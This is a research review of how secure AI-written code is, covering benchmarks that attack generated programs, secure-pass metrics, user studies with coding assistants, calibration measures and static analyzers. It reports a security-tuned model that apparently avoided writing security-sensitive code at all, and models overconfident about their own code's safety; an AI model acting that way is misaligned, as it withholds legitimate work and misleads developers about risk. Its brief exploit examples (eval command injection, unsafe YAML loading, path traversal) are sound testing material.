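In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare and colleagues (2022) took real vulnerabilities that developers had introduced into C and C++ projects, cut each program off just before the faulty lines, and let Copilot continue. Copilot reproduced the original flaw about 33 per cent of the time and the developers' later fix about 25 per cent of the time, and wrote something else in the remaining cases. It repeated older vulnerabilities more often than recent ones. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

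The design makes that conclusion nearly inevitable. The collection included only cases in which a person had introduced a flaw, so the human failure rate was 100 per cent before the experiment began. A second programmer given the same unfinished files would also have avoided many of the flaws. The experiment does test whether Copilot simply repeats the mistakes in its training data. Copilot often repeated them, but in most cases it did not.

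A fairer comparison needs human code that nobody selected for its flaws. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori used 507,044 functions (285,249 in Python and the rest in Java) from nearly 17,000 GitHub projects. They prompted ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder with the description of each function, then ran Semgrep's security rules on the original and the three generated versions, more than two million functions in total.

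| Author | Python functions flagged | Average lines | Java functions flagged | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 12.7 | 3.0% | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT | 8.0% | 6.9 | 8.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 5.2 | 19.6% | 6.7 |
| Qwen-Coder | 5.7% | 4.5 | 6.1% | 6.1 |

The rates for both people and models are far below 40 per cent because most functions don't handle anything an attacker could exploit. Every model did worse than people in both languages, though Qwen-Coder was only slightly worse in Python.

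The difference in length makes the models look better than they perhaps should. Qwen-Coder's Python functions were about a third as long as the human ones, so they had less room for flaws. Semgrep flagged about 13 of its functions per thousand lines, compared with about 4 of the human ones. DeepSeek-Coder also returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python prompts, and an empty answer cannot contain a vulnerability. Whether to count by function or by line depends on whether the short functions do the same job as the long ones. The researchers did not run the code, so they could not establish this.

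Some of the Java flags concern fairly mild problems. Of the 76,678 issues that Semgrep found in DeepSeek-Coder's Java code, 62 per cent were either sensitive information in log files or debugging code left in place. Tutorial code often prints messages to the screen, and a model that imitates it will repeatedly trigger these rules. Excluding both categories for models and humans alike narrows the gap, but DeepSeek-Coder still has nearly five times as many issues as the human programmers, ChatGPT nearly three times as many, and Qwen-Coder only about a fifth more. In Python, the models' characteristic flaw was command injection, which is serious. Semgrep found 13,419 possible cases in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 in the human code.

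The human programmers had several advantages in the comparison. Their functions came from a collection that favours popular projects, whose code has often been reviewed and repaired, while the models supplied first drafts. The programmers also knew the rest of the project, whereas a model given only a description had no information about whether another function had already checked the input. On the other hand, the collection is public and researchers often use it to train language models, so the models may have been trained on some of the human answers, which would make their code look more like human code than it would on new tasks.

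Semgrep may also be better at detecting flaws in model-written code than in human-written code. Models write in a more uniform style than people do, so a rule that matches the usual form of a mistake could catch a model's version and miss a person's more unusual one.

The models are also old. The ChatGPT functions came from the April 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the other two models were compressed versions of models with just over 30 billion parameters. All three wrote single functions in one attempt, whereas a current coding agent can read the surrounding project, see how it handles untrusted input, and run an analyzer on its draft.

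## Attacking whole generated programs to measure their security

The 2021 Copilot experiment, Veracode's series and the Naples comparison all rely mainly on static analyzers, and none shows whether the code works. Other researchers run the generated program, test that it works and then attack it.

### How BaxBench attacks a program

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on web back ends. A back end is the part of a web application that runs on the owner's server, where it answers visitors' requests and often stores their data. Strangers can send it requests, so it has to cope with hostile ones. The researchers wrote 28 scenarios, including a login page, a shopping cart and a service that extracts text from PDFs. They combined each scenario with 14 frameworks (toolkits for building web applications) in six programming languages, giving 392 tasks.

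One scenario is a calculator. A visitor sends an expression such as "1 + 2*3", and the program should return "7". The evaluation goes as follows:

1. The model receives an exact description of the requests and replies, and writes the whole program.
2. The researchers start the program in a container, an isolated environment where an attack can do no harm outside.
3. Functional tests send valid and invalid requests and check the replies.
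4. Scripts by security experts attack the running program, mostly through requests that any visitor could send.
5. For some flaws, the scripts also inspect what the program left behind, such as passwords stored without protection.

The shortest calculator in Python passes the visitor's text to `eval`, which runs text as Python code. It gives the right answer to "1 + 2*3" and passes the functional tests. The attack replaces the arithmetic with an instruction to run `whoami`, a system command that prints the name of the account running the program. When Vero and colleagues tried this on a calculator written by the model Qwen2.5 72B, it returned "root", the administrator account, which has full control of the system. An attacker who can run `whoami` can also run more harmful commands. Another version of the attack creates a file, `danger.txt`, and then checks whether it exists, which detects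 programs that run the command without displaying the result.

The experts refined their attacks by trying them on solutions written by people and GPT-4o. The attacks for each scenario target an average of 3.3 types of flaw, and a program counts as insecure if any attack succeeds. Because the attacks depend on what the program does, not its code, the researchers could use the same scripts for all 14 frameworks.

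In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for 60 per cent of tasks, the most of the 11 models tested. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, at 35 per cent. For each model, attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs. With less popular languages and more complex frameworks, models tended to write fewer working programs and to leave a larger share of them vulnerable.

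### Counting programs that work and are secure

The usual measure of working code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes all the functional tests. Researchers have the model write *n* programs for each task, count the number *c* that pass, and average this quantity over all the tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that all *k* attempts fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass and *k* is 5, 21 of the 252 possible choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 per cent. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to c/n, which is 30 per cent here.

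Secure-pass@k uses the same formula, but *c* counts only programs that pass both the functional tests and the security test. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with secure@k_pass, which is calculated only from the working programs. With one attempt, secure@1_pass is the chance that a working program is secure.

Suppose that a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks. Seventy of the programs work, and 35 of those are also secure.

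| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| secure-pass@1 | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| secure@1_pass | 35 / 70 | 50% |
| "Secure" programs if broken ones count | (35 + 30) / 100 | 65% |

The last row shows how testing only for security can inflate a score. An attack on a program that won't start will fail, so the 30 broken programs count as safe and the score rises from 35 to 65 per cent. A model could score 100 per cent by writing programs that refuse every request. Fu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a model that other researchers had trained to write safer code. It scored 72 per cent on a measure that ignored whether the code worked, but its secure-pass@1 was 29 per cent.

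Secure@1_pass has a different weakness, because a model that solved five easy tasks securely and failed the other 95 would score 100 per cent. The score makes sense only alongside pass@1. Large values of *k* are also less useful for security than for ordinary correctness, because a programmer with five versions can run the functional tests to find one that works but, without a set of attacks, has no comparable way to find a secure one.

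In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) used both functional and security tests on 119 smaller tasks in five languages. For every task, they wrote one secure solution and at least one that worked but was vulnerable, and confirmed that their tests could tell them apart. The security tests check a program's effects, such as whether a C program reads memory outside its allotted space. GPT-4o produced working code in 81 per cent of attempts, and code that was both working and secure in 50 per cent.

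The same researchers tested a version of CodeLlama that its developers had fine-tuned for security. The developers had measured function and security on separate tasks, and found that fine-tuning made the code much safer with no loss of function. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked fell from 31 to 15 per cent, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 14 to 7 per cent. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all. Ordinary functional benchmarks would not reveal this because they seldom require such code.

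### Feature requests from real projects

BaxBench tests programs written from scratch, but coding agents usually add to existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, which is built from changes in which programmers fixed a known vulnerability in an open-source Python project. The researchers went back to the version before each fix and used an agent to delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent being tested receives the request and the rest of the project, and has to write the feature again.

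The project's existing tests check that the feature works, and the tests that the programmers added with the fix check that it is secure. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. They also read every security test and revised those that only the programmers' own solution could pass, since another solution could be just as secure. This left 186 tasks, in projects that average 236,000 lines of code.

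One task is to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a Python framework. The secure version does a dummy calculation when there is no usable password to check, so that the reply takes about as long as usual. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. It accepted and rejected passwords correctly, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed.

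SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of the 12 combinations of agent and model at writing working code. It produced working code for 57 per cent of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8 per cent, so about four in five working features had the vulnerability, even though the instructions included a general reminder to consider security. As with the Copilot scenarios of 2021, the figure does not carry over to ordinary work, because every task is one where a vulnerability is easy to introduce, and in this case a human programmer had already introduced it.

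### Thirteen models in October 2026

Kadam ran both benchmarks on current models, along with CWEval and a set of programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. The three closed models, available only through their companies' services, were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The other ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table gives the range within each group when the models had one attempt at each task:

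| Percentage of tasks | Contest problems solved | CWEval, working and secure | BaxBench, working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (3) | 67–70 | 73–75 | 56–59 |
| Leading open-weight models (7) | 41–62 | 57–69 | 40–52 |
| Smaller open-weight models (3) | 22–28 | 45–49 | 26–33 |

Security rose with general programming ability. The correlation between contest results and BaxBench secure-pass rates was 0.97, where 1 would put all thirteen data points on a rising straight line. Much of that correlation comes from the gap between the groups, and the closed models' results are too similar to show clearly whether the pattern holds among them. Even the weakest closed model scored more than 20 points above the best BaxBench result of early 2025.

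Results were less encouraging on SusVibes, where every closed and leading open-weight model passed the security tests on fewer tasks than the functional tests, by 38 to 44 percentage points. Kadam found a gap of only 1 to 8 points on a benchmark that tested whether working code was also maintainable.

A gap of 40 points means that 40 per cent of all tasks ended in working but insecure code, not that 40 per cent of the working code was insecure. In 2025, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had a gap of 45 points, because 57 per cent of its features worked and 12 per cent both worked and were secure. About four in five of its working features were therefore vulnerable. A hypothetical successor with 90 per cent working and 50 per cent also secure would have a gap of 40 points, but fewer than half of its working features would be vulnerable. Security can therefore improve a good deal while the gap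 barely narrows. For the owner of a project, though, the gap is a fair measure of how much vulnerable code would get past the functional tests.

### How the surrounding code affects security

Models in the SusVibes tasks may fail because they don't know how to write the safe version, or because they never see the rule their code has to follow. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed CASE-Bench to separate these explanations in *A.S.E 2.0*. Its 145 tasks come from 144 real CVEs in 51 open-source projects, in seven languages. Ten security experts removed the vulnerable part of each program, typically about ten lines, and described what it should do without naming any attack or defence. The model has to replace the missing lines with no indication that the task concerns security.

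The experts validated the tests and the attack for each task in both directions, on code they knew to be vulnerable and on code they knew to be safe:

| Version of the program | What should happen | Tasks where it did |
|---|---|---|
| The original, vulnerable version | Functional tests pass, attack succeeds | 145 of 145 |
| The project's own fix | Functional tests pass, attack fails | 145 of 145 |
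| A different secure version | Functional tests pass, attack fails | 143 of 145 |
| A version that refuses every request | Functional tests fail | 145 of 145 |

The first two rows show that the attack's result depends on the vulnerability and not on something else about the program. For the third, a reviewer wrote a secure version before seeing the project's fix, to make sure the tests would accept other good solutions. The fourth guards against the error in the worked example, where broken programs passed as secure. Six tasks failed that check at first, so the experts strengthened the functional tests for those tasks. People later examined a sample of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 95.7 per cent.

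One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library that divided by zero when it read a GIF file with a stated width of zero. The library's functions for reading other image formats reject such files, but its GIF reader did not. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write the missing part of the GIF reader, giving it different selections of code from the project. Four of the selections had no check for zero width, and with these the model's code passed the functional tests but failed against a zero-width GIF in every run. When the selection included the function for reading Targa images, the model copied that function's check and its code blocked the attack every time.

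Given only the file to be completed, six models overall produced working code in 57 per cent of attempts and secure working code in 12.6 per cent. The researchers then added code from elsewhere in the project, using eleven retrieval methods that others had designed to help models write working programs. The most effective method raised the share of working code by 8.2 percentage points. No method raised the share of secure working code by more than 3.7 points, a gain that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

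When the researchers gave the models exactly the relevant safeguards (the project's own checks and security rules) and the path that untrusted data takes through the program, the secure share rose to 24.8 per cent, about double the starting figure. Missing information therefore explains part of the problem, but 37.5 per cent of attempts still produced working code that the attack could exploit.

Yu and colleagues also changed one element of the prompt at a time. Removing one type of safeguard lowered the secure share by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Adding one insecure piece of code from the same project raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 points, even with the safeguard still present. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points, so the increase came mainly from the insecure code, not the longer prompt. This is much stronger evidence that models imitate the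 code around them than the pair of Copilot scenarios from 2021, which differed in several ways.

An agent can search the whole project for safeguards. The researchers gave the tasks to Claude Code and to two versions of SWE-agent, for 1,305 runs in total, and the relevant safeguard appeared in only 27 to 36 per cent of the runs. Where the project contained similar but insecure code, the agents came across it in 43 to 51 per cent of runs. About 71 per cent of their searches were for something functional, such as a file format, and 9 per cent were for a security concept. The agents wrote more working code than models given a fixed selection of code, but only 16 to 18 per cent of their attempts were both working and secure.

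When the agent saw the safeguard and used it, 34.5 per cent of runs were secure, compared with 12.7 per cent when it never saw the safeguard. Some of that difference may be because safeguards are easier to find in easier tasks. In 41 per cent of the runs where the safeguard appeared, the agent did not use it, and only 15.8 per cent of those runs were secure.

A task from OpenEMR, a medical records system, shows why. Any logged-in user could amend a patient's record because the page that saved amendments did not check for the right permission. The name of that permission appeared only in a different file, and several similar pages had no check at all. When the models were given only the page's file, none of their 18 attempts was secure. When they were also given the rule, they wrote 12 secure versions, and in another four attempts the code checked the permission only after processing the amendment.

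### Where analyzers and attacks disagree

Yu and colleagues also ran two static analyzers, CodeQL and Joern, on all 28,984 working programs from their main experiment and compared the alarms with the results of the attacks:

| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer raises an alarm | 13,167 | 1,901 | 15,068 |
| Analyzer raises no alarm | 8,778 | 5,138 | 13,916 |
| Total | 21,945 | 7,039 | 28,984 |

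The two methods disagreed on 36.8 per cent of the programs. The attacks succeeded against 76 per cent of all the programs, while the analyzers flagged 52 per cent, so a study that relied on the analyzers would have made the models look considerably safer than they were. Most of the disagreement came from exploitable programs that the analyzers missed. Many of these contained a faulty check, such as a limit that was off by one.

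The 1,901 alarms over programs that resisted the attack are harder to judge, because some are false but others may point to real flaws that the attack did not trigger. Peng and colleagues illustrate both missed flaws and false alarms with a small function that should redirect visitors only to approved web addresses. One CodeQL rule caught two insecure versions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a safe one.

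Such errors can also make an improvement in security look smaller than it is. The analyzers in the CASE-Bench comparison flagged 60 per cent of the exploitable programs and 27 per cent of the others. If those rates stayed constant and the share of exploitable programs fell by 10 points, the share flagged would fall by only 3.3 points, because the analyzers would have missed 40 per cent of the newly safe programs before and would still flag 27 per cent of them.

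### Why Veracode and Kadam report different trends

Veracode's average pass rate hardly moved between 2025 and summer 2026, yet Kadam found that more capable models wrote more secure code. One reason is that a secure-pass rate depends on whether the code works, while Veracode's pass rate does not. A model that writes more working programs gets a higher secure-pass rate even if the same proportion of them are secure. For example, if half of all working programs are secure, an increase in working programs from 60 to 90 per cent raises the secure-pass rate from 30 to 45 per cent.

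That is only part of the explanation, because working programs also seem to have become more secure. In early 2025, o1 had a BaxBench pass rate of 60 per cent and a secure-pass rate of about 29 per cent, so about 48 per cent of its working programs were secure. The closed models in Kadam's comparison had secure-pass rates of at least 56 per cent, so at least that share of their working programs was secure, and more if some programs did not work. This assumes that the two studies ran the benchmark in comparable ways.

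The mix of flaws also matters. Half of Veracode's tasks test for cross-site scripting or log injection, which models almost always fail to prevent, so its average changes slowly. Only 8 of the 28 BaxBench scenarios test for either flaw. The attacks by Vero and colleagues also show that Veracode's low scores for these flaws are not due only to false alarms. Among working programs that could have had the flaw being tested, cross-site scripting attacks succeeded against 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the model, log injection against 91 to 100 per cent, and SQL injection against no more than 14 per cent. The log injection result comes from a single scenario, but the three flaws rank in much the same order in Veracode's results.

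Static analysis is too simple an explanation for the difference. Kadam also counted analyzer warnings, and found that security issues per thousand lines fell as model capability rose, with a correlation of −0.97. Analyzers can evidently distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. But a correlation measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so an analyzer that misses many flaws could still rank models correctly while understating the differences between them.

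The choice of models probably explains much of the remaining difference. Kadam compared small open-weight models with the strongest closed ones at a single date, so the models varied widely in ability. Veracode averages results across the models it tests in each round, so weaker new models can hold the average down while the best ones improve. The two sets of results are compatible if stronger models are safer overall but still fail on the flaws Veracode tests most heavily.

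### Untested attacks and familiar tasks

Vero and colleagues call their secure-pass rate an upper bound on the true rate, since other attacks might succeed where theirs failed. Yu and colleagues tested for this by writing three variations of the attack for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently. The variations succeeded against 7.3 per cent of the programs that had resisted the original attack. They still test only for the vulnerability in the original CVE, so they would miss any other vulnerability in the generated code.

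CASE-Bench is also limited to vulnerabilities for which the experts could rebuild the old software and reproduce the attack. Of the 236 CVEs they tried to turn into tasks, they dropped 41 because the software would not build and 30 because the attack did not work. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about flaws that are hard to demonstrate, even if those are common in practice.

Models may also have seen the tasks in training. Kadam notes that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of whether generated code works, in February 2026 because of this contamination. The BaxBench scenarios have been public since early 2025, so some of the improvement since then could come from training on them. The tasks in SusVibes and CASE-Bench come from public projects, where a model could have learned either the repaired code or the vulnerable original. Contamination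 could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it would be on new work.

Yu and colleagues checked CASE-Bench for signs of contamination. When they rewrote 40 tasks so that the code looked different but behaved the same, the secure-pass rate changed by at most 1.6 points. Excluding generated code that nearly copied the original or repaired version did not change the ranking of the retrieval methods. They still do not rule out contamination, since only 19 of the 145 tasks come from CVEs dated 2024 or later.

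## The Stanford user study and what programmers believe about generated code

The benchmarks run attacks against code exactly as a model wrote it. In practice, a programmer usually works with the code before it goes into the finished product, and may fix a flaw, overlook it or add another. To measure the programmer's effect, researchers give an assistant to some participants but not others and compare the code each group submits.

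### Five tasks, with and without an assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at Stanford University and reported it in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). Of the 47 participants, 40 were students. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. Participants with the assistant typed requests in a separate panel and copied whatever they liked from the answers.

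Two raters judged every solution for correctness and security. A solution counted as secure only if it had no security mistakes:

| Percentage of participants | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Secure and correct, with assistant | Secure and correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21 | 43 | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Open files in one folder only (Python) | 12 | 29 | 6 | 21 |
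| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36 | 50 | 24 | 43 |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

In the encryption task, about half of the assisted group wrote plainly insecure code, compared with two of the 14 participants who worked without the assistant. Some used ciphers that only swap one letter for another. In the signing task, the most common mistake was a weak source of random numbers, which came with the library used in the assistant's code. One participant with 44 years of programming experience added a missing import line, wrote tests for correctness and submitted the insecure answer once it passed them.

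For the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes that check but leads out of the folder. Participants who got this right either knew to resolve the path first or learned it from a web search. For the C task, the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, nobody copied its output directly, and the results were mixed.

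A sixth task, to display a user's text in a browser, resembled the greeting page. Perry and colleagues dropped it because many participants opened a message box instead of adding the text to the page. Some used the assistant to add the text to the page itself, but none of them made the text safe first.

The evidence for harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the p-value was 0.056, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. This means that if the assistant had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 5.6% of the time. In the same analysis, no single task met the stricter cutoff used when testing several at once.

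The database result is also inconsistent. According to the text, 36 per cent of the assisted group and 7 per cent of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection (p = 0.041). The results table gives 21 per cent for the control group, and only that figure makes the control group's answers add up to 100 per cent. With 21 per cent, the p-value would be about 0.3. Still, the assisted group did worse in four of the five tasks, and in all five if solutions must work as well as be secure.

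### Confidence and distrust

After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The group with the assistant averaged higher on all five tasks. Among people whose encryption was insecure, those with the assistant averaged 3.5 and those without it averaged 2.0, though the second figure may come from only two people.

Participants with the assistant also rated their trust in it. On every task, those who wrote secure code trusted it less than those who did not. On the folder task, average trust was 1.5 among those who wrote secure code and 4.0 among the rest. On the signing task, where only one assisted participant wrote a secure solution, the averages were 1.0 and 3.5.

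Distrust may have made participants check more carefully, or knowledge may have made them distrust the assistant. Someone who already knows how to resolve a path will notice that the assistant did not, and will trust it less. Participants rated their trust after the work, so the ratings don't show which explanation is right. Some of the behaviour fits the second: in the database task, participants with security experience copied 7 per cent of the assistant's outputs, and the others copied 25 per cent. If knowledge explains the difference, a warning to be sceptical will not help much, because a sceptic who doesn't know about paths still won't find the flaw. One participant, unsure about a property of the key, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

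### Why "Lost at C" found less harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 people, nearly all students, up to two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half had an assistant modelled on Copilot. Three researchers then read every submission together and recorded the security bugs.

Later papers often misreport the result. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, says that the assistant caused 10 per cent more security bugs. But 10 per cent was the limit that Sandoval and colleagues chose for a non-inferiority test, a method from medicine that checks whether a treatment's side effects exceed a tolerable amount. For severe bugs per line, the assisted group passed this test on functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly failed it on functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). In both cases, it averaged fewer severe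 bugs per line than the control group.

The comparison here also depends on whether bugs are counted per function or in total. The assisted group had slightly more severe bugs per compiling function, 2.21 against the control group's 2.09. It also completed many more such functions, 204 against 139, so it submitted 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290 from the control group. On these figures, a company that used the assistant to write more code would have more bugs to fix, even though each line was no worse.

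Several differences in design could explain why the two experiments disagree:

- **The type of mistake.** Three of the Stanford tasks were in Python, and a secure answer often depended on one choice, such as which library to use. If the assistant chose badly, the whole answer was insecure. Memory errors in C can occur on almost any line, and both groups in *Lost at C* made plenty. The Stanford experiment's own C task showed no clear harm either, which makes this the best-supported explanation.
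- **The way people used the assistant.** At Stanford, participants could ask for a complete answer, and may have skipped the web search that would have warned them. Sandoval's participants got a few lines at a time inside code they were already writing. They wrote 60 per cent of the lines themselves, and 63 per cent of the bugs were in those lines.
- **Time and measurement.** Two weeks leave more room for checking than two hours. Perry and colleagues counted people with a secure answer, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs.

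The models also differed. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) blame inconsistent methods for much of the disagreement in this literature. They recommend giving everyone identical instructions and testing whether the code works before analyzing its security.

Chance may also account for some of the gap. The Stanford control group had 14 people, so each person represents seven percentage points. If two of the six who encrypted the text securely had made a mistake, the control group's score would have fallen from 43 to 29 per cent, not far above the assisted group's 21 per cent.

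Random assignment makes it fair to compare two groups of students, but it does not show how large the effect would be for professionals. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which students and professionals wrote code of similar quality, while Perry and colleagues expect working developers to have stronger security backgrounds and more reason to test. Neither experiment included the coworkers, scanners and release procedures that might catch a flaw at work, or the deadlines that might cause developers to miss one.

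### Experiments with professional developers

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the newer experiments, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They hired freelancers to build part of a Flask website with registration, login and a personal list of links, and told everyone to pay attention to security. The analysis covers 159 people: 53 without AI, 53 with the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 with the paid version. Each submission got a score from 0 to 5 for avoiding five kinds of vulnerability.

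The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and people trusted the paid version no more than the free one. Programming experience improved security. Jost and colleagues chose the sample size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also excluded 30 people after assigning them to groups, mostly for using the wrong tools, which may have made the groups less comparable.

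Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied security APIs, the ready-made functions that programmers call for jobs such as encrypted connections. Each of 44 professional Java developers did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account through OAuth, which gives an application access without showing it the password.

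Copilot helped developers a great deal in writing working code. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23 with Copilot. But nobody wrote a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, no one's code checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could have posed as the server.

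Since every solution failed, the experiment could not show whether Copilot changes the share of programs that are secure. It could only compare how often developers made particular mistakes, and the rates were similar. Nineteen of 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it allowed outdated encryption standards or did not specify a standard.

Developers agreed they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. Three with Copilot and eight without it said their code was insecure, a difference that was not significant. Overconfidence was therefore common with or without an assistant, which complicates the Stanford finding that the assistant made it worse. The standard was strict, though, because a developer who made one of the six possible mistakes counted as wrong about security, just like one who made all six.

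### What developers do with an agent

In the experiments so far, people asked an assistant for code and then used it themselves. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent. Most rated their trust in AI code between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several compared the agent to a junior colleague whose work needs checking.

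They behaved less cautiously. In most places the paper says that all 14 left security out of their first prompt, though one passage says 12 did. Only two caught a flaw that the task had not pointed out. One was building a page for editing a user's profile and noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it pointed out an attack the developer had not considered.

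Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI moves security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. The interviews fit this, and one developer admitted to becoming lazy and no longer reading code line by line. But the study had no group working without an agent and no record of how participants worked before, so it cannot establish that anything changed. Participants may also have taken less care in a short exercise with no consequences than they would in a real job. One was satisfied with the agent's output but said it would not have been good enough at work.

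### Measuring calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the actual chance that the code is sound. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that for people who review agents' pull requests, the right level of trust also depends on the risk of the change and the credibility of the evidence.

Most surveys can't show whether developers' trust in generated code is calibrated. In an industry survey cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, 56.4 per cent of software professionals said insecure suggestions were common. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025, and many said they kept between a quarter and half of the generated code. Those answers don't show whether the code they kept was better than the code they discarded.

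Measuring calibration requires a stated probability that each program is secure and a test of that program. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three language models estimate the chance that their own code was secure, then ran exploit tests on it. All three models tended to be overconfident, so a developer cannot safely rely on a model's estimate.

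The same measures would work for people. Suppose that a developer judges 100 programs:

| Stated chance that the program is secure | Programs | Actually secure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| 50% | 40 | 28 (70%) |

The expected calibration error is the average distance between the stated and actual percentages, weighted by the number of programs in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20, or 26 points. The overconfidence gap is the average stated chance minus the actual share, 74 − 64, or 10 points. It is smaller than the calibration error because the developer's excessive doubt about the second group partly cancels the excessive trust in the first. The False Trust rate is the share of all programs that were insecure but that the developer rated at 80 per cent or more. Here it is 24 per cent, and these programs are the most likely to be released without review.

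A developer can be well calibrated and still not know which programs to check. Someone who said "64 per cent" about every program would have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score also reflects how well the developer distinguishes secure programs from insecure ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for secure, 0 for insecure), so lower is better. The developer in the table scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.23 for saying 64 per cent every time without distinguishing between programs at all.

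None of the user studies above can provide these figures, because "agree" on a five-point scale is not a probability. Researchers could easily ask for a percentage instead, but collecting enough answers would be hard. They would need roughly 100 independent programs in a single confidence band to estimate the share that are secure to within about 10 points, and the Stanford experiment produced at most 235 solutions across all bands, five from each person.

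## DeVAIC and the detection of vulnerabilities in generated code

If programmers and their assistants both overlook a flaw, another check has to find it before the code is used. Generated code is often too fragmentary for a static analyzer, the obvious tool for this. Cotroneo and colleagues collected 500 Python snippets from four generators to test DeVAIC, the Naples group's detector. Of these, 65 lacked a necessary import statement, and 39 of the 65 came from GitHub Copilot.

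In their main example, a user asks for code that takes some YAML from a request and loads it into a dictionary. YAML is a text format for structured data such as settings. With simpler names, the core of the answer is this function:

```python
def read_order(text):
    order = yaml.load(text)
    return order
```

`yaml.load` works on ordinary data, such as a product's name and quantity. But a YAML document can also contain instructions to create Python objects, and `yaml.load` may carry them out, including a call to `os.system`, which can run any command on the machine. This flaw is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data. The safe alternative is `yaml.safe_load`, which accepts only plain data such as numbers, strings and lists.

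The analyzers Bandit, CodeQL and PyT reported nothing for this code, which has no `import yaml` line. Semgrep did examine it but missed the flaw.

### How analyzers read a program

Bandit, CodeQL and PyT first parse the code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. In the tree, `yaml.load(text)` is a function call, with branches for the function's name and its input. Python can parse a file without its imports, although Cotroneo and colleagues say that a missing import prevents the tools from building the tree. Without the import, however, the analyzer has no link between the name `yaml` and the library, so a rule about that library may not apply.

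Bandit runs small checks on each part of the program's syntax tree, for example whether a call is to `exec`, which runs text as code. Semgrep compares the program with a library of patterns that look much like code. This kind of pattern matching is fast, but a typical rule checks only one place in the program, so it can't determine whether a dangerous function will receive untrusted input or a harmless constant.

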